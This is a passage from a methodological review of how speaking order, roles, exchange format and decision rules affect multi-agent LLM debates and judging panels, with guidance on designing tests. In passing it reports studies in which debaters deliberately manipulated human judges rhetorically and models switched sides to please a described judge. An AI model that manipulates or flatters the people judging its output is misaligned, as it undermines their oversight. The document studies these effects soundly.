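The same study's results on answer position show how this can happen. The judges often favoured one position, more so after debates than when they answered questions directly. Yet judging every question in both orders left mean accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variance, so Kenton and colleagues recommended randomising the position instead. This is sensible for estimating average accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on a single verdict, because the judge still favours one position and which side benefits is random. Kenton and colleagues also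 generated a new debate for the reversed order, so a verdict that changed between the two orders might have changed because the arguments were different.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) does report a second-speaker advantage. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with three speeches each, judged by a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These questions have no correct answer, so the study measures which side wins, not whether the judge is right. Each of the six pairings held 290 sequential debates, and the second speaker should win about 145 of them if speaking order made no difference. The second speaker won significantly more than that in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

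Many openers in the sequential debates may have lost because they chose the side they were worse at defending, rather than because their opponent had the last word. The opener chose a side, and the opponent had to take the other. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own earlier answer to the question. Openers often switched to the side that seemed likely to please this judge, but the real judge had no such personality and was instructed only to be objective. Carro and colleagues found that models won more often when they defended the position they had originally held.

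Changing which model opened didn't fully solve this, because if both models chose the same side, that side opened both debates and the other side spoke last in both. The judge also tended to favor one side whichever models were arguing. Across the twelve sequential debates on a question, it chose the same side 86% of the time on average. A cleaner test would assign the sides and have each side open half of the debates.

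The debaters' relative ratings also changed depending on whether they argued in turn or at the same time. Carro and colleagues rated each model using Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a higher number means more expected wins. In sequential debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were about level, at −54 and −60. In simultaneous debates, GPT-4o was clearly ahead, at −35 to Gemini's −88. A researcher who uses debates to rank models could therefore get a different ranking by changing the format.

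In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), human judges seemed to favour the first speaker. Each of 369 participants read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story. The debaters took turns giving six speeches in total, which participants had to read in order before giving a verdict. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In most debates one side used a deliberate rhetorical manipulation, but this doesn't explain the gap, which was wider in the debates without one (75% against 32%).

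The stories themselves might explain the 22-point gap, however. There were only four, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The true side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Depending on how the stories are paired, the difference in average accuracy between the pairs is 29, 14 or 8 points. A 22-point gap could therefore arise simply because the true side happened to open in the easier stories. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test treats the verdicts as independent of the story. Running each story again with the other side opening would separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story.

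Speaking first and speaking last can both be advantages. The first speaker's account of the case can shape how the judge reads everything after it, and the last speaker can attack that account without being answered. Which advantage matters more could depend on the judge, the length of the debate and how much the second speaker finds to rebut. People who read one speech at a time may also respond differently from a model that receives the whole transcript at once. The evidence for each advantage has a serious weakness, so a tester should expect some effect of order without assuming its direction.

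### Panels that speak in turn

The evidence for an advantage in speaking early is clearer in panels. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested ten combinations of one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The panels answered multiple-choice exam questions rather than grading texts, and spoke in turn for four rounds before taking a majority vote. With the same models and questions, the researchers changed only whether the strong model spoke before or after the two weak ones.

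To measure influence, they first asked every model for its answer without any discussion. They then looked at the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed and the panel adopted one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the panel adopted its answer.

| | Strong model's influence | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model speaks last | 58.8% | 66.4% |
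| Strong model speaks first | 79.8% | 68.8% |

On their own, the strong models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weak ones 41.3%, so the panels did better than their strongest member in either speaking order. The 21-point difference in influence raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. The influence measure covers about 45% of the questions, so speaking order changed whose answer won on roughly 9% of all questions. On some of those, the weak models had been right, and on others both answers were wrong.

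Speaking order had a larger effect on influence when the models were closer in ability. For each extra point in the strong model's lead in solo accuracy, the advantage of speaking first fell by about 0.4 points. A much stronger model kept more of its influence when it spoke last. The effect on accuracy showed no such pattern.

Some of the effect may come from being outnumbered. When the strong model speaks last, the second weak model has already read the first one's answer, so the strong model may face two colleagues who agree with each other. When it speaks first, it faces nobody. Putting it between the two weak models would help to separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that order. They didn't test a simultaneous exchange either, so the study can't tell us whether speaking in turn is better or worse overall. (ChatEval's early result of 60% against 55% in favour of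 speaking in turn is too fragile to fill this gap.)

Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable restored part of the influence it lost by speaking last. Its influence rose by 9.6 points, and the panel's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%. Also prompting the weak models to be more agreeable raised the strong model's influence further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell to 67.2%.

Speaking early and appearing early in a prompt can have opposite effects. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which agents first wrote their views independently. The researchers then changed the order of these views in the next round's prompt, and the views shown later had more influence. Even a panel whose members respond at the same time therefore needs a rule for the order in which each member reads the others' messages.

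Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied a task much closer to grading. Their panels read 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and chose one of five verdicts on who was at fault in each. The researchers selected accounts on which the forum's readers disagreed. Each discussion ended when all members agreed or after four rounds. Because these conflicts have no correct verdicts, the study shows how the exchange changes judgements but not which judgements are better.

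This table gives the results for pairs of models in simultaneous exchange. A verdict counts as changed if it differs from the model's own verdict in round 1.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Changed verdicts | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% | 11.5% |
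| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% | 17.4% |

The discussion ended once the two models agreed, so a model could change its verdict only when they disagreed at first. Claude changed its verdict in 83% of its disagreements with GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 changed its own in 9%. When paired with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on six of the 1,000 dilemmas.

GPT-4.1 had seemed the least likely of the three to change its verdict, but in a sequential exchange it became the most likely to conform. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately on nearly 90% of the dilemmas, compared with 66% when the two judged independently, so it apparently followed Claude on about a quarter of them. A likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 could be influenced only before it had stated a verdict. This fits Qian's finding that stated choices rarely change.

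When GPT-4.1 went first, the pair agreed in round 1 on 40% of the dilemmas, well below the 66% they reached independently. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict therefore seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it. With the same prompts, the two models agreed in round 1 on 40%, 66% or 90% of the dilemmas, depending on which model, if either, saw the other's verdict before giving its own.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also fitted a statistical model to the verdicts from all these discussions, to estimate how much each agent that had already given a verdict in the current round changed the odds of the next agent giving the same one. The odds were multiplied by 9.20 for GPT-4.1, 5.21 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude, where 1 means no effect. For DeepSeek-V3.2, which they tested separately, the estimate works out at about 0.5, so that model tended to move away from the verdicts it had just read.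 These models have since been replaced, and the numbers won't carry over to their successors. But because the models differed so much, a tester can't assume that a new one will follow the first speaker.

With all three models in one panel, the order of the second and third speakers also affected the verdicts. When GPT-4.1 opened and Claude spoke last, the panel found the account's author blameless in over 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second instead. Nearly all these panels reached agreement whatever the order, so unanimity is weak evidence that a verdict was secure.

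Merely mentioning a discussion in the prompt seems to have changed many of Gemini's first-round verdicts, even in simultaneous exchange. Gemini found the author blameless in about 51% of dilemmas in the first round of a discussion, but in only about 27% when it judged alone with a prompt that did not mention one. The two sets of verdicts matched on 54% of the dilemmas for Gemini and about 86% for GPT-4.1. It is safer to mention the discussion only after the judges have given their first verdicts.

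### Agreement and interaction

Some designers choose an exchange format because it makes agents engage with each other or reach agreement faster. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) measured both in a small case study. Three small models debated for two rounds to forecast how 20 world events would affect inflation, with five random seeds per event. The study did not score the forecasts for accuracy.

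It compared four protocols. In the first, agents read only what others had written earlier in the same round. In the second, they read only messages from the previous round. The third, called rank-adaptive, added a model that scored the agents after round 1, tended to let the better ones speak earlier in round 2 and silenced the worst one. In the fourth, agents never read each other's messages.

Interaction is the share of messages that name another agent along with a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Convergence compares the variance of the forecasts in the two rounds:

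C = 1 − (variance in round 2 / variance in round 1),

with negative values set to zero. If the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.01, C is 0.75.

| What agents read | Interaction | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages from the same round | 0.320 | 0.434 |
| Messages from the previous round | 0.282 | 0.359 |
| The previous round, rank-adaptive | 0.256 | 0.647 |
| Nothing | – | 0.325 |

Zargari Marandi concludes that there is a trade-off between interaction, which was highest when agents read the same round, and convergence, which was highest in the rank-adaptive protocol. The first two rows are the closest to a comparison of sequential and simultaneous exchange, and they showed no significant difference on any measure. In most sequential exchanges, however, the agents also read all the earlier rounds, so this is not quite the usual comparison.

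The difference in interaction may simply reflect how often agents had a message to respond to. Over two rounds, four of the six messages come from an agent that has just read another agent's message when agents read the same round, compared with three of the six when they read the previous round. Dividing each protocol's interaction rate by its share of such messages gives 48% for the first and 56% for the second, which reverses the ranking.

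Convergence scores also need careful reading, because agents that never read each other's output still scored 0.325. The score rises when the spread of forecasts happens to shrink but can't fall below zero when the spread grows, so random changes alone can produce a positive average. The rank-adaptive protocol scored far higher, but it also removed one of the three agents from the second round, and dropping an outlying forecast can reduce the variance without any agent changing its forecast. For a panel of graders, faster agreement is worth having only if the verdicts are at least as good, and this study can't show that they are.

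### How an average can hide unstable verdicts

An invented example shows why a tester should look beyond average accuracy. Three judges rule on the same 100 questions. Each question gets two sequential debates, with the true side speaking first in one and second in the other. Every judge is right in both orders on 60 questions and wrong in both on 10. The judges differ on the remaining 30, where the arguments are close.

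Judge A always sides with the second speaker on the 30 close questions. Judge B sides with the first speaker on 15 of them and the second speaker on the other 15. Judge C ignores the order and gets 15 right and 15 wrong.

| Judge | True side first | True side second | Average | Verdicts that change with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 75% | 30 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |

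All three judges have the same average accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for each order shows that judge A is sensitive to order, but judge B still looks as steady as judge C. Only comparing the two verdicts on each question shows that 30 of judge B's verdicts depend on who spoke first.

Randomising the speaking order would give each judge an average accuracy of about 75%, which is fine for comparing whole systems. But someone whose essay or claim is among the 30 cases where the verdict changes with the order would get a verdict that could have gone the other way. Running both orders identifies these cases. Judge A gives the same verdict twice on 70 questions and is right on 60 of them, or 86%. The other 30 can count as ties or go to a human.

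### Testing the effect of order

Simultaneous exchange is the best default when a study isn't about speaking order, since it removes that order altogether and gives every agent the same opportunities to reply. It is also cheaper to check, because a tester can rearrange finished speeches without generating new ones. For a debate before a judge, the procedure is:

1. Assign the sides, and have each model defend both answers to every question. Letting a debater choose its side mixes the effect of the choice with the effect of speaking first.
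2. Save the finished debate and show it to fresh copies of the judge in four versions, combining both presentation orders of the transcript with both positions of the answers. Swap the speeches within each round, but keep the rounds in sequence.
3. If the final system will use a sequential exchange, generate a second debate with the other side opening. Do this for every question, so that the speaking order doesn't depend on which questions happen to be easy.

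In a sequential panel, two agents have two possible speaking orders, three have six and four have 24. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran every order for their panels of two and three, which is practical for most small panels. For larger ones, a tester can rotate the order so that each agent takes each place once. With rotation alone, though, each agent follows the same neighbour every time except when it speaks first, and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. Running each rotation backwards as well gives each agent a second neighbour to follow, and takes ten orders for five agents instead of 120.

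If all the agents use the same model and the same prompt, changing their order only changes their names. The useful test is then to compare a sequential exchange with a simultaneous one, keeping the number of rounds and the decision rule the same. In a simultaneous panel, the tester should still shuffle the order in which each agent reads the other agents' messages.

Either kind of study also needs repeat runs with the order unchanged. If 30 of 100 verdicts change when the order is reversed and 28 change when it stays the same, there is little sign of an order effect, although the verdicts are clearly unstable. If only five change when the order stays the same, most of the 30 probably depend on the order.

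The results should give accuracy for each order, the average over all orders, and the share of items whose verdict changes between orders, alongside the share that changes when the same order is repeated. For items without correct answers, the distribution of verdicts in each order can replace accuracy. If the panel gives scores, the tester should report how far each item's score moves between orders, because gains on some items and losses on others can cancel out in the mean.

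## How the settings act on one another

Changing one setting at a time is a sound test only if the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the others. If the settings do interact, the tester may never run the best configuration. Motger and colleagues note that such interactions are largely unstudied. Zargari Marandi points out that researchers usually vary the models while keeping the number of agents, the rounds and the decision rule fixed, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the effects of the other settings.

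### The interaction contrast

Suppose a panel can have neutral or diverse roles, and simultaneous or sequential exchange. These accuracies are invented:

| | Simultaneous exchange | Sequential exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral roles | 70% | 69% |
| Diverse roles | 67% | 75% |

A tester starts with a panel that uses neutral roles and simultaneous exchange and scores 70%. Switching to diverse roles lowers the score by three points. With neutral roles again, switching to sequential exchange lowers it by one point. The tester concludes that neither change helps and keeps the original panel, although making both changes would have given 75%.

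The interaction contrast measures how far the effect of the roles depends on the exchange:

(both changed − only exchange changed) − (only roles changed − neither changed)

The contrast here is (75 − 69) − (67 − 70) = 6 − (−3) = 9 points. Comparing the effect of the exchange with and without diverse roles also gives 9. A contrast of zero would mean that the two effects add up. The average effect of diverse roles in this table is +1.5 points, which is a poor summary because they add six points under one exchange and subtract three under the other.

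Testing whether two settings interact requires all four combinations of them, and published studies often lack one. Xu and colleagues prompted their strong model to be less agreeable when it spoke last, but not when it spoke first. The prompt improved the panel's accuracy, but without the fourth combination we can't tell whether it corrects for a bad speaking order, as they suggest, or helps just as much in any order.

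The contrast also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracies or from errors. A change that halves the errors raises one panel's accuracy from 60% to 80% and another's from 90% to 95%. The contrast in accuracy is 5 − 20 = −15 percentage points, even though both panels lost the same share of their errors. When one panel's accuracy is close to 100%, it helps to compare errors as well as accuracies.

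Roles and models can interact strongly. In Song and colleagues' essay study, the strict role raised Qwen3.5-9B's error far more than Gemma3-27B's. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) found a much smaller interaction when it varied the chair's persona in a clinical panel. An autocratic chair raised the share of decisions to operate immediately from 60% to 97%, and from 50% to 80% after the researchers changed the model behind the chair and deputy. The second increase was 7 points smaller than the first, a difference of less than one of the ten cases, so this test could have detected only a large interaction.

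### Three roles in six orders

*More Debate, Same Evidence* varied the order of three agents with different roles on a panel that judges whether the supplied evidence supports a claim. The agents are a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat. The skeptic looks for faults in the claim. The advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and rejects a claim mainly when support is clearly missing or contradictory. The domain expert checks that the evidence covers every entity, quantity and relation in the claim.

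The agents judge independently at round 0, then read one another's arguments and judge again. Two matching votes decide the verdict. If there is no majority, the skeptic can reject the claim; otherwise the panel abstains, which counts as an error. Every item went through all six orders of the three agents. The table compares the panel's average accuracy with that of a single judge running on GPT-5 mini. (Composed joins four claims from WiCE, all of which must be true.)

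| Dataset | Items | Single judge | Panel | Difference | Gap between best and worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 250 | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | 2.0 |
| Composed | 200 | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | 3.5 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (not significant) | 1.6 |
| HaluEval | 250 | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (not significant) | 2.4 |
| WiCE | 500 | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (not significant) | 4.0 |
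| SciFact | 250 | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | 8.0 |

On SciFact, the panel scored 81.2% in its best order and 73.2% in its worst, so a researcher who ran only one order could have found it level with the single judge or eight points behind. Some of the differences between orders are probably due to chance, because repeated runs of one configuration on 120 other items varied by about 3.3 points. The study didn't repeat runs with the order unchanged, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but a difference of eight points is hard to explain that way.

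Panels leaned towards rejecting claims when the skeptic spoke first and towards accepting them when the advocate did. This would be an interaction between role and order, since reordering three identical agents would have no such effect. Whether the effect helps would then depend on the dataset. Putting the advocate first should help on datasets where the panel rejects too many supported claims and hurt on those where it accepts too many unsupported ones. The study gives no figures for the effect in each order, and it treats the link with the dataset as a hypothesis.

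The meaning of "speaking first" is also unclear. If all the agents judge alone and then read the completed judgements, the exchange is simultaneous. Order can then change only how the prompt lists the arguments, so the study measured presentation order, unless the agents also read one another's new messages during the second pass.

On WiCE, the only dataset where the study tested the effect of showing agents the earlier discussion, accuracy was 83.6% when agents could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. This 4.8-point gain is larger than the effect of order on most datasets. The comparison is the closest the study comes to testing discussion with the model held constant, and it shows a gain on a dataset where the panel scored below the single judge. However, the study gives no margin of error for the gain, and 83.6% is higher than the panel scored on WiCE in any of the six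 orders, so these runs must have differed in some way from those that tested order.

The second-pass arguments contained little new material. The study measured their distance in meaning from everything written at round 0, and the median was 0.068, where zero means no new content. Agents could still have benefited from reading them, because a point one agent has already made may be new to another. An agent that adopts another's point will also score low on this measure, even if the point corrected its verdict.

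The study concludes that the panel mostly changed the threshold for accepting a claim. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for the single judge, and rejected unsupported ones about as well. On RAGTruth, it accepted fewer supported claims and rejected more unsupported ones. But these comparisons are between GPT-5.5 Chat and GPT-5 mini, and two models can have different thresholds even without any discussion.

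The study's main limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it didn't test a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge with the same prompt. Without that baseline, the 8.5-point gain on VitaminC could come from the better model, the roles, the extra calls, the decision rule or the discussion. Comparisons within the panel, such as those between orders, don't have this problem.

A second comparison on three datasets used a reasoning model as the single judge. The panel's advantage fell from +8.5 to −1.3 points on VitaminC and from +2.0 to −2.3 on RAGTruth, while WiCE stayed slightly negative. These new differences don't match the panel scores in the table. The reasoning model scored 73.4% on WiCE, so the table's score would put the panel 7.5 points ahead, but the study reports the panel 2.3 points behind. The panel or the items must therefore have changed too. On VitaminC, the panel falls behind whichever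 panel score is used, because the reasoning model reached 90.9%.

### Repairing the role prompts

Poorly written role prompts might have caused the panel's errors. To test this, the study had a model examine the panel's failures and rewrite the prompts, and kept the versions that did better on a small development set. It then compared the original prompts with seven alternatives on 120 new items.

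The best alternative, a rewrite of the skeptic's prompt, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, and by 5.0 points on another 120 items. The first gain had a p-value of 0.016, or about 0.11 after correcting for the seven alternatives. Another alternative tied with the best one on the 24 development items but scored 2.5 points below the original prompts on the new items. The starting accuracy of 53.3% is also puzzling, since the panel averaged about 74% across the same six datasets in the main comparison.

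The winning prompt corrected seven items, all of which the original panel had abstained on, and introduced no new errors. Among other changes, it told the skeptic to reject a claim, rather than abstain, when support was missing. The new prompt may therefore have helped because the decision rule allowed abstentions and the scoring method penalized them. Forcing the original panel to choose might have produced some of the same gain without a new prompt.

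On 49 of the 120 items, the panel was wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. In 40 of these cases, it rejected a supported claim. The decision rule limits how much a better skeptic could reduce the panel's errors, because two votes decide a verdict and the advocate and domain expert tended to be wrong together (error correlations of 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset). On WiCE, the skeptic's errors correlated only weakly with the advocate's (0.29), but a correct dissent from the skeptic still loses two to one when the other two agree.

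### Putting the right answer last

Speaking last weakened the strong model in Xu and colleagues' sequential panels. However, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which they cite on the order of views in a prompt, found that the last position was the most influential. It used ten copies of one model, which answered logic, geometry or maths questions alone before reading one another's answers and revising their own.

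The paper uses "role" to mean the answer an agent holds, and the "position" of a role to mean where that answer appears in the text the others read. The agents have no role prompts, so the experiment varies presentation order in a simultaneous exchange. The "truth last" arrangement puts the correct answers at the end. Because this requires knowing which answers are correct, Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last. The table shows accuracy for some of their nine models.

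| Model and task | Independent vote | Discussion, usual order | Truth last | Most common answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, logic | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The truth-last gains show how far position can sway a panel, but a tester could not achieve them in practice. Putting the most common answer last scored up to 9.6 points higher than the usual order, but it still did worse than an independent vote in five of the 27 combinations of model and task.

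The benefit also depends on panel size. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), reports results for three to ten agents. With Qwen2.5-7B on the geometry task, putting the most common answer last lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with three agents and raised it by 3.6 points with ten. For the 7B DeepSeek model, the gain grew from 1.6 to 9.6 points.

These experiments don't establish that a good agent should speak early in a sequential exchange and appear late in a simultaneous one. They used different models and tasks, and one changed the position of a stronger model while the other changed the position of correct answers. The first speaker's influence in *More Debate, Same Evidence* also doesn't fit this pattern, if the order there only changed how the prompt listed the arguments. Testing both positions under both kinds of exchange, with the same agents, would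 show whether the best position depends on the kind of exchange.

### What changes along with the decision rule

The decision rule is the setting most likely to change others unnoticed, because it often also determines when the discussion stops. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) set out to change only the rule. Three agents with expert personas discussed each question and settled it by one of four kinds of voting or one of three levels of consensus. The table gives averages for voting and for consensus, leaving out approval voting, which often ended in ties because agents approved everything. SQuAD scores measure overlap with the reference answer, and the others are accuracies.

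| Task | Llama 3 8B: voting | consensus | Llama 3 70B: voting | consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA, knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

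Kaesberg and colleagues used the 8B results to recommend voting for reasoning tasks (the last three rows), where it led by 13.2 points on average, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. Two thirds of voting's lead comes from MuSR, where the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under consensus. With the 70B model, the leads shrink to 4.4 and 0.7 points. Only the SQuAD gap remains large. Voting did better there when the passage contained an answer, and consensus did better when it didn't.

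The rules also changed the discussions. Under consensus, agents had to state whether they agreed with the previous message, and the discussion stopped as soon as enough of them did, after 1.42 rounds on average. Voting panels could not vote until the third round and averaged 3.38 rounds. The gap on SQuAD could therefore come from the decision rule, the length of the discussion or the requirement that agents state whether they agree.

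The type of exchange mattered too. The agents normally spoke in turn. When each wrote an independent first draft instead, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average, but hardly at all under majority consensus. A fully simultaneous version gained 7.4 points with voting. It can't be tested with consensus, because these consensus rules require an agent to agree with a previous message.

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that whether consensus or voting worked better depended on the model. Their panels answered 264 yes-or-no questions about whether articles of the Japanese Civil Code support a statement. Consensus scored 3.7 and 3.4 points higher than voting with two models of about 30 billion parameters, but 2.1 and 4.0 points lower with two 8-billion-parameter models. Its lead over voting was 5.5 points larger with Qwen3-32B (+3.4) than with Qwen3-8B (−2.1). Scores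 varied between runs by up to about three points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Voting beat consensus with Qwen3-8B but lost with larger models. Nguyen and colleagues think small models give in too easily when they have to agree. The number of rounds could also differ, because voting panels always talked for three rounds while consensus panels could stop early. The extra rounds are unlikely to explain why voting won with Qwen3-8B, since longer discussions made that model less accurate in a separate test. They might explain why voting lost with the larger models.

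Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, removed part of this problem by applying several rules to the same recorded discussions. The agents answered questions in turn for up to five rounds. The rules could still stop a discussion at different points. One of them stops when the agents' answers are concentrated enough, which it measures by entropy:

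H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, stopping when H < H_max (1 − e^(−0.14n))

Here pᵢ is the share of agents who give answer i, n is the number of agents, and H_max is the entropy when all possible answers are equally common. When three agents split two to one, H is 0.92. With four possible answers, the limit is 0.69, so the discussion continues until all three agree. With ten, the limit is 1.14, so two matching answers are enough to end the discussion. The same formula therefore requires unanimity on MMLU but only a majority on the ten-option MMLU-Pro. The token counts for GPT-5-mini panels exactly match those of the unanimity rule on MMLU and those of the majority rule on MMLU-Pro.

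Another rule uses GPT-5-mini as a separate judge. If the agents disagree after the first round, the judge scores each agent's argument on eight criteria, and the answer with the highest average score leads. The agents then speak again and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads both times, it wins. Otherwise the system takes a majority vote.

On 100 MMLU questions with three agents, the judge raised the accuracy of panels of Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, from 60.4% under majority voting to 67.2%. It added only 0.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and nothing for GPT-5-mini, the strongest, which stayed at 91.2%. Part of the difference between Phi-4-mini and GPT-5-mini is a ceiling effect, because removing the same share of errors from the GPT-5-mini panel would have gained only 1.5 points, which is hard to detect with 100 questions. The gain also depends on the task.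 On questions about contracts, the judge improved the Phi-4-mini panels by just 0.4 points.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, is a far stronger model than the Phi-4-mini agents, so the 6.8 points don't show that judging arguments is better than counting votes. Alone, GPT-5-mini answered 90.8% of the same MMLU questions correctly, so asking it directly would work much better than having it judge Phi-4-mini's arguments. A fairer test would use the same model for the judge and the agents, or add GPT-5-mini to the panel as an ordinary voter.

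To isolate the effect of the decision rule, a tester can fix the number of rounds and apply each rule to the same saved verdicts. This works for votes, averages and a separate judge that reads the finished transcript. Forced consensus needs its own discussions, because agents told they must agree may argue differently. Those discussions should run for the same number of rounds as the others.

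## Choosing which configurations to test

Three settings with three levels each make 27 configurations, and adding a fourth makes 81. A tester can start from one configuration and change one setting at a time, run every combination (a full factorial design), or run a fraction of the combinations, chosen so that each level of a setting appears equally often. These designs differ in how many configurations they require and which effects they can detect.

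### One change at a time

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used the first design. Its panels solved logic puzzles rather than grading texts. In each puzzle, several characters make statements, and the agents must work out who always tells the truth, who always lies and who may do either.

The starting configuration, or anchor, had three agents on different models, one strong, one medium and one weak at these puzzles. The agents could not see each other's stated confidence. They went through the list of characters once, discussing them in a fixed order, and then voted on each character. Wu and colleagues made five variations of the anchor and ran a mix of 100 easy and hard puzzles per configuration. The estimates below are for the share of characters the panel identified correctly, and come from a regression on 745 observations.

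| Setting | Change from the anchor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | add a fourth agent, the strongest | +6.6 points, significant |
| Team composition | other mixes of models, or three copies of one | strong teams did best, all-weak teams worst |
| Confidence | agents see each other's | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Order of discussion | agents agree on it themselves | no significant effect |
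| Depth | two passes through the list | +1.9 points, not significant |

"Order" here means which character the agents discuss first, so the study provides no evidence about speaking order. In each pass, the agents debate and revise once for every character, so a pass is longer than a round.

Discussion itself seemed to help a lot. The share of four-character puzzles that the panel solved completely rose from 17% to 69%, and the share of eight-character puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. These gains may be so much larger than those of grading panels because agents can check a proposed solution against the puzzle's statements. Some of the improvement may also come from a supervisor model, such as GPT-5, which read the discussion and broke ties in the final vote.

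The design works only if each variation changes one thing. Adding the strongest agent made the team larger, but it also made the team better on average and allowed two-against-two splits, which gave the supervisor more to decide. Doubling every member of the team would have been a cleaner test of size.

Each result also applies only to configurations near the anchor. Wu and colleagues report that order, depth and visible confidence made a negligible difference in a team of weak agents, but the design they describe varies those settings only around the mixed team. Supporting a claim about weak teams requires varying the settings in a weak team. Measuring an interaction between two settings also requires additional runs, to cover all four combinations. Changing one setting at a time is still a good way to check whether a single change harms a working system.

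### A full design, worked through

Suppose three agents, all running on the same model, judge 600 items with known human verdicts. The tester wants to compare:

- 1, 2 or 4 rounds;
- no roles, complementary roles (one agent checks facts, one completeness, one clarity) or opposed roles (strict, neutral and lenient);
- simultaneous exchange, sequential exchange, or sequential exchange with the speaking order reversed.

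That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 configurations. Every panel starts with independent judgements at round 0, so a panel with R rounds needs 3 × (R + 1) calls per item. If the tester runs every configuration separately, one combination of roles and exchange needs 6 calls per item for one round, 9 for two and 15 for four, or 30 in all. There are nine such combinations, so the total is

30 × 9 × 600 = 162,000 calls.

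Most of these calls repeat work. First judgements depend on the roles but not on the exchange, so each role set needs only one round 0:

3 role sets × 3 agents × 600 items = 5,400 calls.

A four-round discussion also contains the verdicts after rounds 1 and 2, so each combination of roles and exchange needs only one run:

9 combinations × 4 rounds × 3 agents × 600 items = 64,800 calls.

The total falls by 57% to 70,200. This assumes that the agents don't know how long the discussion will last, and that a few discussions actually run short give similar results. The saved first judgements also provide an independent vote for each role set and three runs of a single judge without a role.

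Three of the 27 configurations are repeats, since reversing the order of agents without roles only swaps their names. They are still worth running, despite the extra 7,200 calls, because the differences between them and the unreversed runs show how much results vary by chance.

With the full grid, the tester can estimate the average effect of each setting from nine configurations per level. The tester can also check whether any two settings interact, and whether that interaction depends on the third. Averaging over nine configurations reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't remove the sampling error from the choice of items, because every configuration judges the same 600.

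### A planned fraction

The next table shows a third of the grid. Each cell gives the exchange to use with that number of rounds and those roles.

| | No roles | Complementary roles | Opposed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | simultaneous | sequential | reversed |
| 2 rounds | sequential | reversed | simultaneous |
| 4 rounds | reversed | simultaneous | sequential |

Every level appears three times, and every pair of levels from two different settings appears once. If the settings don't interact, the tester can estimate each setting's effect from nine configurations by comparing the averages at its levels.

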